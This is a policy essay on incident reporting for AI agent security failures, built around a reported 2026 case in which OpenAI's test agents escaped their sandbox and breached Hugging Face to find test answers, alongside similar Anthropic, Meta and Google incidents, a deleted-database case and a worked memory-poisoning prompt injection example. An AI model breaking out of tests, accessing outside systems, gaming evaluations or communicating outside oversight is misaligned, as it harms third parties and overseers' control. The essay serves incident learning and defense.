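# Incident reporting for AI agent security failures: voluntary schemes, binding rules and the missing means of shared learning

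## What incident reporting is for, and what counts as an AI agent incident

Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated body when a system has failed or nearly failed. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and drug makers have done it for decades. Regulators use the reports to hold operators to account, and other operators use them to avoid the same failure.

The main argument for extending incident reporting to AI is that its harms are hard to foresee. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a regulator who receives reports of harm does not have to list the possible harms in advance. It also argues that the cost is modest because companies pay for reporting only after an incident.

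Failures are hardest to foresee with AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or other software. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent asked to arrange a trip may read its user's email, log in to several websites and pay for a hotel before anyone checks what it has done. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that an event in an older AI system may come down to one input and one output. An agent's failure runs through a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. The agent also combines tools and outside data as it works, so the conditions behind a failure may never have existed during testing.

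### The agent as target and the agent as source

An attacker can target an agent by planting instructions in material that the agent reads but its operator did not write, such as web pages, documents and incoming mail. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the message. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists the case as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

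An agent can also be the source of the harm, with no attacker involved. Pustozerova and colleagues point to recent cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is one of them. (American federal guidance has a narrower term, "control incident", for an agent that significantly oversteps its operator's limits without anyone telling it to.)

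Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose much the same division in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They distinguish "AI under attack", where the AI is the target, from "AI-induced incidents", where the AI is the cause.

Some events fall into both categories. An attacker may hijack an agent and use it to damage someone else's system. And when an agent breaks into someone else's network unprompted, the event is a malfunction for its developer and an intrusion for the network's owner. Pustozerova and colleagues write that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious actor who exploits a system and an operator who is harmed as a result. An unprompted break-in may involve no malicious actor, and the agent's operator is not the injured party.

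A reporting scheme limited to attacks would miss many harmful failures. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 publicly disclosed events from 2022 to September 2026. Of these, 92 were failures that no adversary triggered, and 87 of those caused real harm. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Only 2 of the 199 vulnerabilities that reached the registry through responsible disclosure had caused harm. These figures cover only public events, so they cannot show how often agents fail. They do show a gap in testing, because InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases for agent security, includes only failures that an attacker triggers.

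Definitions also differ on whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the definitions in use in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts only events that led to harm, such as injury, property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes "near harm". Under Raunak and Cihon's working definitions, an attack on an AI system qualifies if it "imminently jeopardizes" security, but an AI-induced incident qualifies only if it caused harm. An agent that entered a stranger's server without permission and changed nothing could fall outside both of these definitions. The server's owner would probably still call that a security incident, because the term ordinarily means any event in which someone or something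 accesses, alters, disrupts or exposes a system or its data without authorisation.

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, place it on a scale from hazard to situation to near miss to harm event. For an agent, the hazard might be the ability to find software flaws. It becomes a situation when someone leaves the agent's test environment connected to the internet. A failed attempt by the agent to log in to an outside server is a near miss, and a successful login that exposes customer records is a harm event.

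Most of what can be learned comes from incidents that cause no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Yet people seldom report near misses. A 2026 survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, found that 70.5% had seen at least one in the past year, but only 30.8% of those nurses had formally reported any. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

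### Sharing, reporting and response

Writers on AI policy often use "reporting", "sharing" and "disclosure" as if they were the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities:

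| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a qualifying event, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Who | Developers, researchers, governments | Usually a company, to an authority | The affected company's own teams, with outside help |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and recovery |

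Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test and enters a hospital's booking system. Response means cutting off the agent's access and helping the hospital recover. Reporting means filing a notice with the authorities. Sharing means telling other developers which configuration mistake let the agent out, and it may happen weeks later or without any legal duty.

Rules that blur these activities cause predictable problems. A company will tell its peers less if what it tells them can trigger a duty to notify a regulator. If a rule demands a finished root-cause analysis by a deadline suited to a quick alert, companies will submit guesses. Lawmakers may also assume that a duty to report creates the capacity to respond, when the office receiving the reports may have nobody who can act on them.

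The Frontier Model Forum is most concerned about the reporting threshold, the conditions an event must meet before someone has to report it. It wants mandatory reports for clearly defined serious events and voluntary sharing for near misses and early warnings. This position suits its members, who would have to file the reports. The Forum also runs its own information-sharing arrangement and takes no part in mandatory reporting.

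Still, a 2015 study of hospital staff, *Fix and forget or fix and report*, supports the worry about low thresholds. A nurse in the study described picking up the wrong intravenous fluid, noticing, and putting it back. Officially that was a near miss and required a form, but the nurse said "we would drown in paperwork if we did that".

A threshold can also be too narrow. Wei and Heim describe state laws on data breaches that exempted encrypted data. Companies then did not disclose breaches even when thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. A precise threshold therefore helps only if it is set in the right place, and nobody has much experience of setting one for agents.

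### How one organisation's failure protects another

The configuration mistake that let an agent into the hospital's booking system may exist at a dozen other developers. They will benefit from the incident only if someone detects it, reports it, analyses it, passes on the lesson, corrects the fault and checks that the correction worked. A shared learning mechanism is a standing arrangement that collects incidents from many organisations, analyses them and returns the lessons.

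An incident can't be reported if nobody detects it, and the agent may carry on. Automated monitors don't catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The evidence may also be split among several organisations. For example, a hospital might see a strange login and a cloud provider might see the traffic, but only the developer can see what the agent was doing.

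If a developer detects an incident and fixes its own test environment without reporting it, the knowledge stays with the developer. This is the nurse's "fix and forget" at the scale of a company. Outsiders cannot tell whether the incident was a one-off or the tenth of its kind.

WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) warns that an incident report seldom gives a definitive view of causes, and that health systems too often rely on local opinion when they need a proper investigation. Without such investigation, other developers may hear that an AI agent "went rogue" when the useful fact was an open network connection.

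Dissemination means sharing the finding with people who were not involved. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, a 2021 review, describes an American reporting system for radiotherapy in which users can search other people's incidents and near misses involving similar technology. Without a system like this, each organisation has to suffer the failure itself before it can learn from it. Dissemination needs more care in security than in radiotherapy, because a detailed account of a weakness can help attackers who read it before everyone has fixed it.

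*Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* (2023) recommends turning each lesson into an action with a date, resources and a person responsible, because circulating information does not reliably change what people do. WHO likewise rates alerts, new guidelines and one-off training as relatively weak ways to change practice. Correction may be harder still with AI. A developer can quickly close an open connection, but a model's tendency to work around obstacles is probabilistic, and Wei and Heim note that such faults are not easy to fix in the model itself.

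Follow-up is the easiest step to neglect. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a 2025 review of the English health service, cites a survey of staff who had filed incident reports. Only 28% had heard what action followed, and 60% had seen similar incidents again. Without follow-up, nobody knows whether the correction worked, and people who hear nothing back have less reason to report again.

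### The choices in designing a scheme

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and described the design of a reporting scheme using seven dimensions. They focused on safety and rights and largely set security incidents aside. Their conclusions therefore need some care when applied to break-ins, though the seven dimensions readily apply to them.

| Dimension | What it settles | Options |
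|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | What the scheme is for | Learning; accountability |
| Actors | Who reports, and to whom | Reports from users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments; received by a company, a private body or a government agency |
| Type of incident | What sort of harm is at stake | Safety; rights; security |
| Level of risk materialisation | How far the event must have gone | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
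| Enforcement | Whether the law compels a report | Voluntary; mandatory |
| Anonymity | Who learns the reporter's identity | Open; confidential; anonymous |
| Post-reporting actions | What the recipient does next | Sharing with trusted parties; public disclosure; audit or investigation; regulatory action |

The policy goal of an incident reporting scheme constrains most of its other design choices. A scheme for learning needs people to volunteer their mistakes, but a scheme for accountability may punish those who do. Wei and Heim found that schemes with both goals are rare, and suggest that a government wanting both may need two schemes.

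The purpose of reporting affects who should receive the reports. A regulator can compel answers and impose penalties, which suits accountability. People may more readily trust an agency with no power over them, which is why American aviation regulators handed their best-known voluntary scheme to NASA. AI agents also raise the question of who should report, because the developer, the company using the agent and the owner of the system it entered may each know part of what happened.

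No law obliges anyone to join a voluntary scheme, though members may take on duties when they join. A mandatory regime imposes a duty to report by law or regulation and penalises failure to report. Mandatory regimes mostly cover severe harm, and they can change behaviour as well as collect information. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practice. However, severe events are rare, and a regime limited to them will collect little information about near misses. Voluntary channels can collect that information if people use them.

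Whether people report incidents depends a good deal on what happens to those who do. In confidential reporting, only certain trusted people know who filed the report. In anonymous reporting, only the reporter knows, which offers more protection but can make it impossible to ask follow-up questions. Confidentiality and anonymity may both be hard to guarantee for the largest AI developers, because there are so few of them that a description of the model and the event could identify the company even with its name removed.

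A safe harbour is a legal promise to prevent or limit the use of a good-faith report against the person or company that made it. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Wei and Heim warn that firms that expect a lawsuit may also deliberately write less down, leaving little in even a compulsory report.

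Proposals for AI have tended to leave these matters open. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles on AI incident reporting against their seven dimensions and found that only three covered all seven. Eighteen did not specify whether reporting would be compulsory, 21 did not address anonymity, and 14 did not specify what would happen after a report was received.

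## The Hugging Face breach and the disclosures that followed it

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into the live systems behind its platform. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system ran from start to finish, in many thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several of its services' credentials. It had shut the intruder out, called in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

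Hugging Face did not know whose agents had carried out the attack. It assumed that somebody had intended it, and supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an openly available model that had none.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Four days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own agents had carried out the attack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. During an internal test of their hacking ability, they had left an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company.

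### How the two companies matched their evidence

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August explaining how it made the connection. OpenAI wrote that a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems on 19 July. The agents' breach of Hugging Face had ended six days earlier without triggering this alarm. By 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI treats as a separate chain of events.

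On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Until 20 July, Hugging Face had known what the intruder did to its servers but not who was behind it. OpenAI had the agents' records but had not connected them with the break-in, which it had known about for three days.

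OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the breach. The notice came too late to do more than a little to limit the damage, because the agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI knew it was involved.

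Other victims waited longer to be told. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It was still notifying the owners of those services.

OpenAI published all this without a clear legal duty; a California official later said that the breach fell below the reporting threshold in the state's AI law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But OpenAI probably could not have kept its role secret for long. Hugging Face had already reported the breach to the public and law enforcement, and it had the name of an OpenAI server in its case file. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence that companies will voluntarily disclose incidents that nobody else knows about.

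The disclosures that followed the Hugging Face breach gave outsiders accounts from both the victim and the source. Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI also published paired reports, one from each side of an incident.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI did not mention in its July statement that its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the breach. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed questions that the statement left open. They asked whether OpenAI had observed similar incidents earlier, how long it had taken to detect the breach and how quickly it had alerted the people affected. OpenAI answered most of these questions in its August report.

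The first known sighting came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and found cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Agents also used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, but OpenAI has found no evidence linking the main episode, on 26 May, to the July breach.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research environment. Responders traced the activity to agents taking the same hacking test that later led to the breach. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

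A week later, heavy agent activity took down a shared internal service. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's production systems by 11 July.

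OpenAI's staff saw part of the problem three times in about six weeks. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident either did not know about the messages between agents or did not understand what they meant. They dealt with a real software security fault, which JFrog could fix. But OpenAI put agents back to work on the same kind of test two days later.

An outside scheme could have received a report on 5 July, six days before the agents ran commands at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had opened a formal incident. It would probably have received nothing in May, when nobody seems to have treated the sighting as an incident.

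In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post for general readers published the same day, it wrote that they "should" have. The company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on this test. It estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Under its new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

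### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

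The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, instead of the planned two, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to a narrow period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, so the period given by Fortune (2026), 7 to 13 July, fits the data better than the formal terms do.

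OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a high-level account of the scope and terms. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

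The alert of 27 June and the security incident of 5 July both fall inside the 18 days, but none of the seven questions covers how OpenAI's staff handled them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when remained an open question. OpenAI has since answered much of that question, but in its own account. Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

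Their findings about the agents should also be treated with caution. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

Other developers can use the inquiry to learn a lot about how agents behave in large groups, but much less about why a security team looked at a warning and let the test continue. The second lesson may be more useful to a company that runs similar tests.

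### Anthropic searches its old tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began the review "in response to this incident". It examined 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet.

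By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. In the most serious, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the third, the model stopped after identifying its target as real.

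All three incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and tried to contact the three victims the same day. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other AI companies to do similar reviews.

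The evidence that OpenAI's disclosure prompted this search is Anthropic's own statement, which it repeated a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This is credible because a company gains little by crediting a rival with prompting it to look for its own failures, and because the timing fits. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI explained that the agents had come from a test. Hugging Face's earlier notice, of 16 July, had described an attack by unknown outsiders, which gave AI developers no particular reason to check their own tests.

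The search also uncovered something that might otherwise have stayed hidden, since the records had been available for up to three months and the two victims Anthropic reached knew nothing about it. Nobody outside Anthropic was pressing it to explain a break-in, whereas OpenAI would soon have come under pressure from Hugging Face's investigation. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's that companies will sometimes volunteer incidents only they know about.

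The news that OpenAI's agents had reached somebody else's systems from a supposedly sealed test was enough for Anthropic to begin checking its own tests. A description of OpenAI's software flaw would not have led Anthropic to its own mistake, because OpenAI's agents had forced their way out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's had used a connection that was already open. OpenAI's statement of 21 July was preliminary, and its full report came more than three weeks after Anthropic had published. A shared learning mechanism could do a lot of good by passing on a short early warning and leaving the full analysis for later.

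### Meta and Google

Two more companies soon confirmed similar incidents, but the evidence does not show that OpenAI's disclosure also prompted those confirmations.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's statement to 5 August. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, credits the news site The Information with the first report, which he dates to 6 August. Willison (2026) quotes CNN's coverage, in which a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta told Osmonbekov that its model had behaved much as other companies' models had, and promised a "full retrospective". It is still unclear when the incident happened, when Meta found it and what led Meta to look.

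The Wall Street Journal made Google's case public on 18 September. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), which carries the Journal's story, reports that the break-ins happened in May, again during a test by Irregular. A Google vice-president said the company's Gemini model had guessed login details for three websites that it took to be part of the exercise. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Google confirmed the details and that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information.

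Four months passed between the break-ins and the news of them. TechSpot accuses Google of keeping the incident quiet for months in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), but how long Google kept quiet is unknown because the date it found out is not established. There is also no evidence that Google went looking because of OpenAI.

Another possible explanation is that Irregular, the testing company in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, alerted Meta and Google. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular then began its own investigation. If it also alerted other customers, one company's disclosure still helped others, but through a common supplier. No public evidence shows whether this happened. OpenAI's disclosure clearly led Anthropic to search, but its link to the Meta and Google cases is only plausible.

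Anthropic's first incident took place in April and Google's in May, both involving the same kind of configuration problem at the same testing company, Irregular. A reporting scheme would have had nothing to pass on before Google's test, because nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew about the mistake until July. If somebody had noticed the April incident and warned Irregular's other customers, Google could have checked the connection before its test.

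In July, KQED cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not prove they had no such incidents. Google's break-ins had already happened.

### Incidents that came out by other routes

Some cases emerged with no known link to the search that OpenAI prompted. On 20 July, the day before its Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The evaluator made this incident public, and a reporting duty that applied only to developers might not have covered it.

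In September Reuters tied OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local, citing Reuters, describes the incident as previously undisclosed. By then OpenAI had spent weeks reviewing what its agents had done and had published a long report. The review may have missed the hijacking, which would call for better monitoring, or OpenAI may have known about it and not published it, which would call for a stronger duty or incentive to disclose.

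On 9 October Anthropic also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In July one of its models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

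Anthropic's July review had searched more than 140,000 records, but only from its cybersecurity tests, and the company still took about two months to notice a different kind of incident. A competitor's warning can help a company decide where to look, but it cannot replace routine monitoring of what its agents do.

The known dates for these incidents are as follows, all in 2026.

| Incident | Date of event | Date of detection | Date of notice to victim | Date of publication | Who revealed it |
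|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use other people's Hugging Face accounts | 13 and 26 May | Unknown | Unknown | 26 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | Reuters |
| OpenAI model leaves a test and posts to GitHub | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 20 July | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: week of 13 July; OpenAI: 19 July, linked to the breach on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (intrusion); 21 July (source) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
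| OpenAI agents use accounts on four other services | July | By 28 July | Unknown; notices still going out on 28 July | 28 July | OpenAI |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three reached) | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts without authorisation in a UK government test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
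| Meta model breaks into another company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | The Information; Meta confirmed it |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | 18 September | Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed it |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October | Anthropic |

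## What a report on an agent incident has to record

An investigator can tell from the dates of an incident how quickly a company noticed it. To explain why the agent did what it did, the investigator also needs to know what the agent read, what it remembered and which actions it took. Most existing report forms collect little of this.

Sidhu and colleagues compared three incident reporting templates. The European Commission asks for a product's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version, followed by open questions such as "What went wrong with the system?" The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes asking for technical documents that describe the model. The OECD comes closest to what a report on an agent incident needs, because it asks how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted.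 Sidhu and colleagues also drafted their own template, which has a single free-text box for both autonomy and outside tools.

Forms like these suit a product that fails in the same way for everyone. Much of software security works on that basis. Researchers catalogue a flaw under a standard number, the maker issues a patch and customers install it. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that every component of an agent may work as intended, and the weakness may lie only in how the components interact during one run. A serial number identifies the product but not the web page the agent had just read, the note it had saved the week before or the message it had received from another agent, and perhaps nobody had tested that combination.

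### The fields and their purpose

Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts from universities and industry about what a report on an agent security incident should contain, and drew up a preliminary scheme of 17 fields. The fields describe the agent trace, which is the chronological record of an agent's prompts, messages, tool calls, memory changes and permissions.

| Field | Contents | Question for the investigator |
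|---|---|---|
| Message histories | All messages between user and agent | What did anyone ask the agent to do? |
| Reasoning tokens | The text the model produces while working out its next step | Why did it appear to choose that step? |
| Data provenance | The source and version of outside data, or a copy | Where did its information come from? |
| Data reads and writes | Everything the agent read or changed, including its memory | What information did it have, and since when? |
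| Theoretical autonomy | What the design let the agent do alone | Where could a person have stepped in? |
| Effective autonomy | What it did alone during the incident | Did a person step in? |
| Trust boundaries | Which components and sources the system trusts | Did untrusted material get through? |
| Available tools | The tools within reach, with versions | What could the agent have done? |
| Effective tool use | Each call, its arguments and the response | What did it do? |
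| Interaction with the operating system | Actions on the underlying computer | What changed on the machine? |
| Agent identity | The identity behind its permissions | Under whose authority did it act? |
| Delegation chain | Every handover since the first person or agent | Who started the task? |
| Authentication tokens | The digital keys it used | Which key gave it access? |
| Defined multi-agent architecture | The planned agents and their roles | Which agents should have taken part? |
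| Actual multi-agent architecture | The agents that ran | Which agents did take part? |
| Orchestration protocols | The rules for coordinating agents | Could a bad instruction spread between them? |
| Communication logs | Messages between agents | What did they tell one another? |

Several fields come in pairs, one for how the system was designed and one for what happened in the incident. Suppose a coding agent writes a program that exposes private data. At one company, an employee clicks "approve" before the program goes live, while at another the agent publishes it without asking. The harm is the same, but the first company needs to improve its reviews and the second needs to introduce them.

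A report also has to record the agent's tool calls. A list of available tools helps a company decide which ones to remove, but only the record of calls shows what happened. A brief report that "the agent sent an email" could refer to several different failures. The agent may have picked the wrong tool, given the right tool the wrong arguments or used harmless tools in a harmful order. The tool itself may have been faulty, or an attacker may have hijacked the agent.

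A model chooses each step based on its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment. Manipulated text may be in the context only briefly, so Pustozerova and colleagues want operators to store the full context in a form that nobody can secretly alter. A version number is enough for outside data that the agent cannot change, but if the agent can write to its own memory, the operator has to keep the contents.

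The identity and delegation fields cover permissions. An agent may have its own account or use an employee's. If it uses an employee's, the company's ordinary logs may show only that the employee opened a file. The delegation chain shows whether the employee asked for the file or one agent told another to fetch it.

A complete record can still be hard to interpret. A log may show that an agent clicked on a certain region of a web page, when the investigator needs to know that it clicked the "approve" button. When agents run in parallel on several machines, the machines' clocks may also be out of sync, which can put events in the wrong order.

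Pustozerova and colleagues don't decide which fields should be compulsory, and they don't test the scheme on a real incident. They designed the scheme for attacks on agents, but they think its description of the agent could also be used when the agent causes the harm.

### From the record to a cause

A trace may contain thousands of steps, so an investigator needs some idea of what to look for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from accident investigation. Aviation investigators trace a crash from the pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. The paper's version traces an agent's failure back through three kinds of cause.

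**System factors** are part of the agent wherever anyone uses it. They include its training data and training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.

**Contextual factors** belong to the particular case, such as a vague request, an unavailable tool or a web page with hidden instructions.

**Cognitive errors** are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues use the term to classify behaviour and do not assume that agents think like people. In their example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription is, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling.

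The cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors lead to that error. This matters because different people can correct different factors. For example, a developer can filter what reaches the model, and a customer can block a malicious website.

Pustozerova and colleagues list the parts of an agent that an operator should record. Ezell and colleagues start with the possible causes of an incident and ask what evidence would test each one. An investigator would need both lists. The one from Pustozerova and colleagues is newer and adds memory changes, delegation, trust boundaries and communication between agents. But its table has no row for the model's exact version, training or recent changes, all of which Ezell and colleagues want developers to document.

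Pustozerova and colleagues describe the earlier framework as one for non-security incidents, but its case study is a security flaw, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had not caught the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would have needed the activity logs and the model's reasoning, which the public advisories did not include.

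### An example: the poisoned ordering guide

Suppose a building firm uses an office agent to read mail, file documents and answer suppliers. On 2 March an employee asks it to summarise a supplier's new ordering guide. An attacker has added an instruction to the guide, in invisible text, for any AI system to remember that the supplier's auditors receive all price files at a certain email address. The agent writes a good summary, but it also saves this claim to its memory as a fact about the supplier.

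On 23 March a second employee asks the agent to send the supplier whatever it needs for a quarterly review. The agent checks its memory and asks another agent with access to the firm's file store to fetch the confidential price file. It then emails the file to the attacker's address. The firm finds out on 10 April, when the supplier mentions that it has no such auditors.

A report on the leak, with some of the fields combined, might look like this:

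| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message histories | 23 March: second employee asks the agent to send what the supplier needs |
| Reasoning tokens | Summary only: the auditors need the price file |
| Data reads and writes | 2 March: agent saves a note about the auditors; 23 March: agent reads the note |
| Data provenance | The note came from the ordering guide; the firm has a copy |
| Autonomy, by design and in effect | Agent may email suppliers without approval; nobody checked this email |
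| Trust boundaries | System distrusts outside documents but trusts its own memory |
| Tools, available and used | Mail, file store and memory available; agents opened one file and sent one email |
| Identity and delegation | Second employee, then office agent, then file agent, all with the employee's permissions |
| Communication logs | Office agent asks file agent for the price file |

The "data reads and writes" field reveals the cause. Without it, the report would be accurate but misleading. It would show that an employee with the right permissions made a vague request, the tools worked, and the agent sent the file to an address it seemed to have for the supplier. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the investigator would probably blame the task definition or the agent's decision, and the firm would tell its staff to write clearer requests. The false note would stay in the agent's memory and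 could affect the next request about that supplier, and nobody would tell the other customers who had received the same guide.

With the field filled in, an investigator can trace the incident back to 2 March. The contextual factor is the poisoned guide. The system factor is scaffolding that let text from an untrusted document into a trusted memory. The cognitive error is the agent's failure to recognise that the line was unreliable. Data provenance matters almost as much as this field, because without it the investigator would find the false note but not know who or what had put it there.

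Even this report does not prove that the note caused the leak. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an agent's action from what justified it, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. A chronological log shows only that the agent read the note before it sent the file. The agent's explanation might help if it cited the note, but agents may cite their inputs by labels such as "in-3". *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) argues that such a label identifies an input only if the investigator can match it to a particular record. The operator therefore has to keep the labels from each run together with the contents of the records they refer to.

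An agent in real use may keep only part of the evidence. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. They copied the computer's disk after each action and compared the copies to see what traces the action left. OpenClaw kept transcripts of messages and tool calls, and stored memories in dated text files. It did not keep the exact context the model received, and it deleted its runtime logs after 24 hours.

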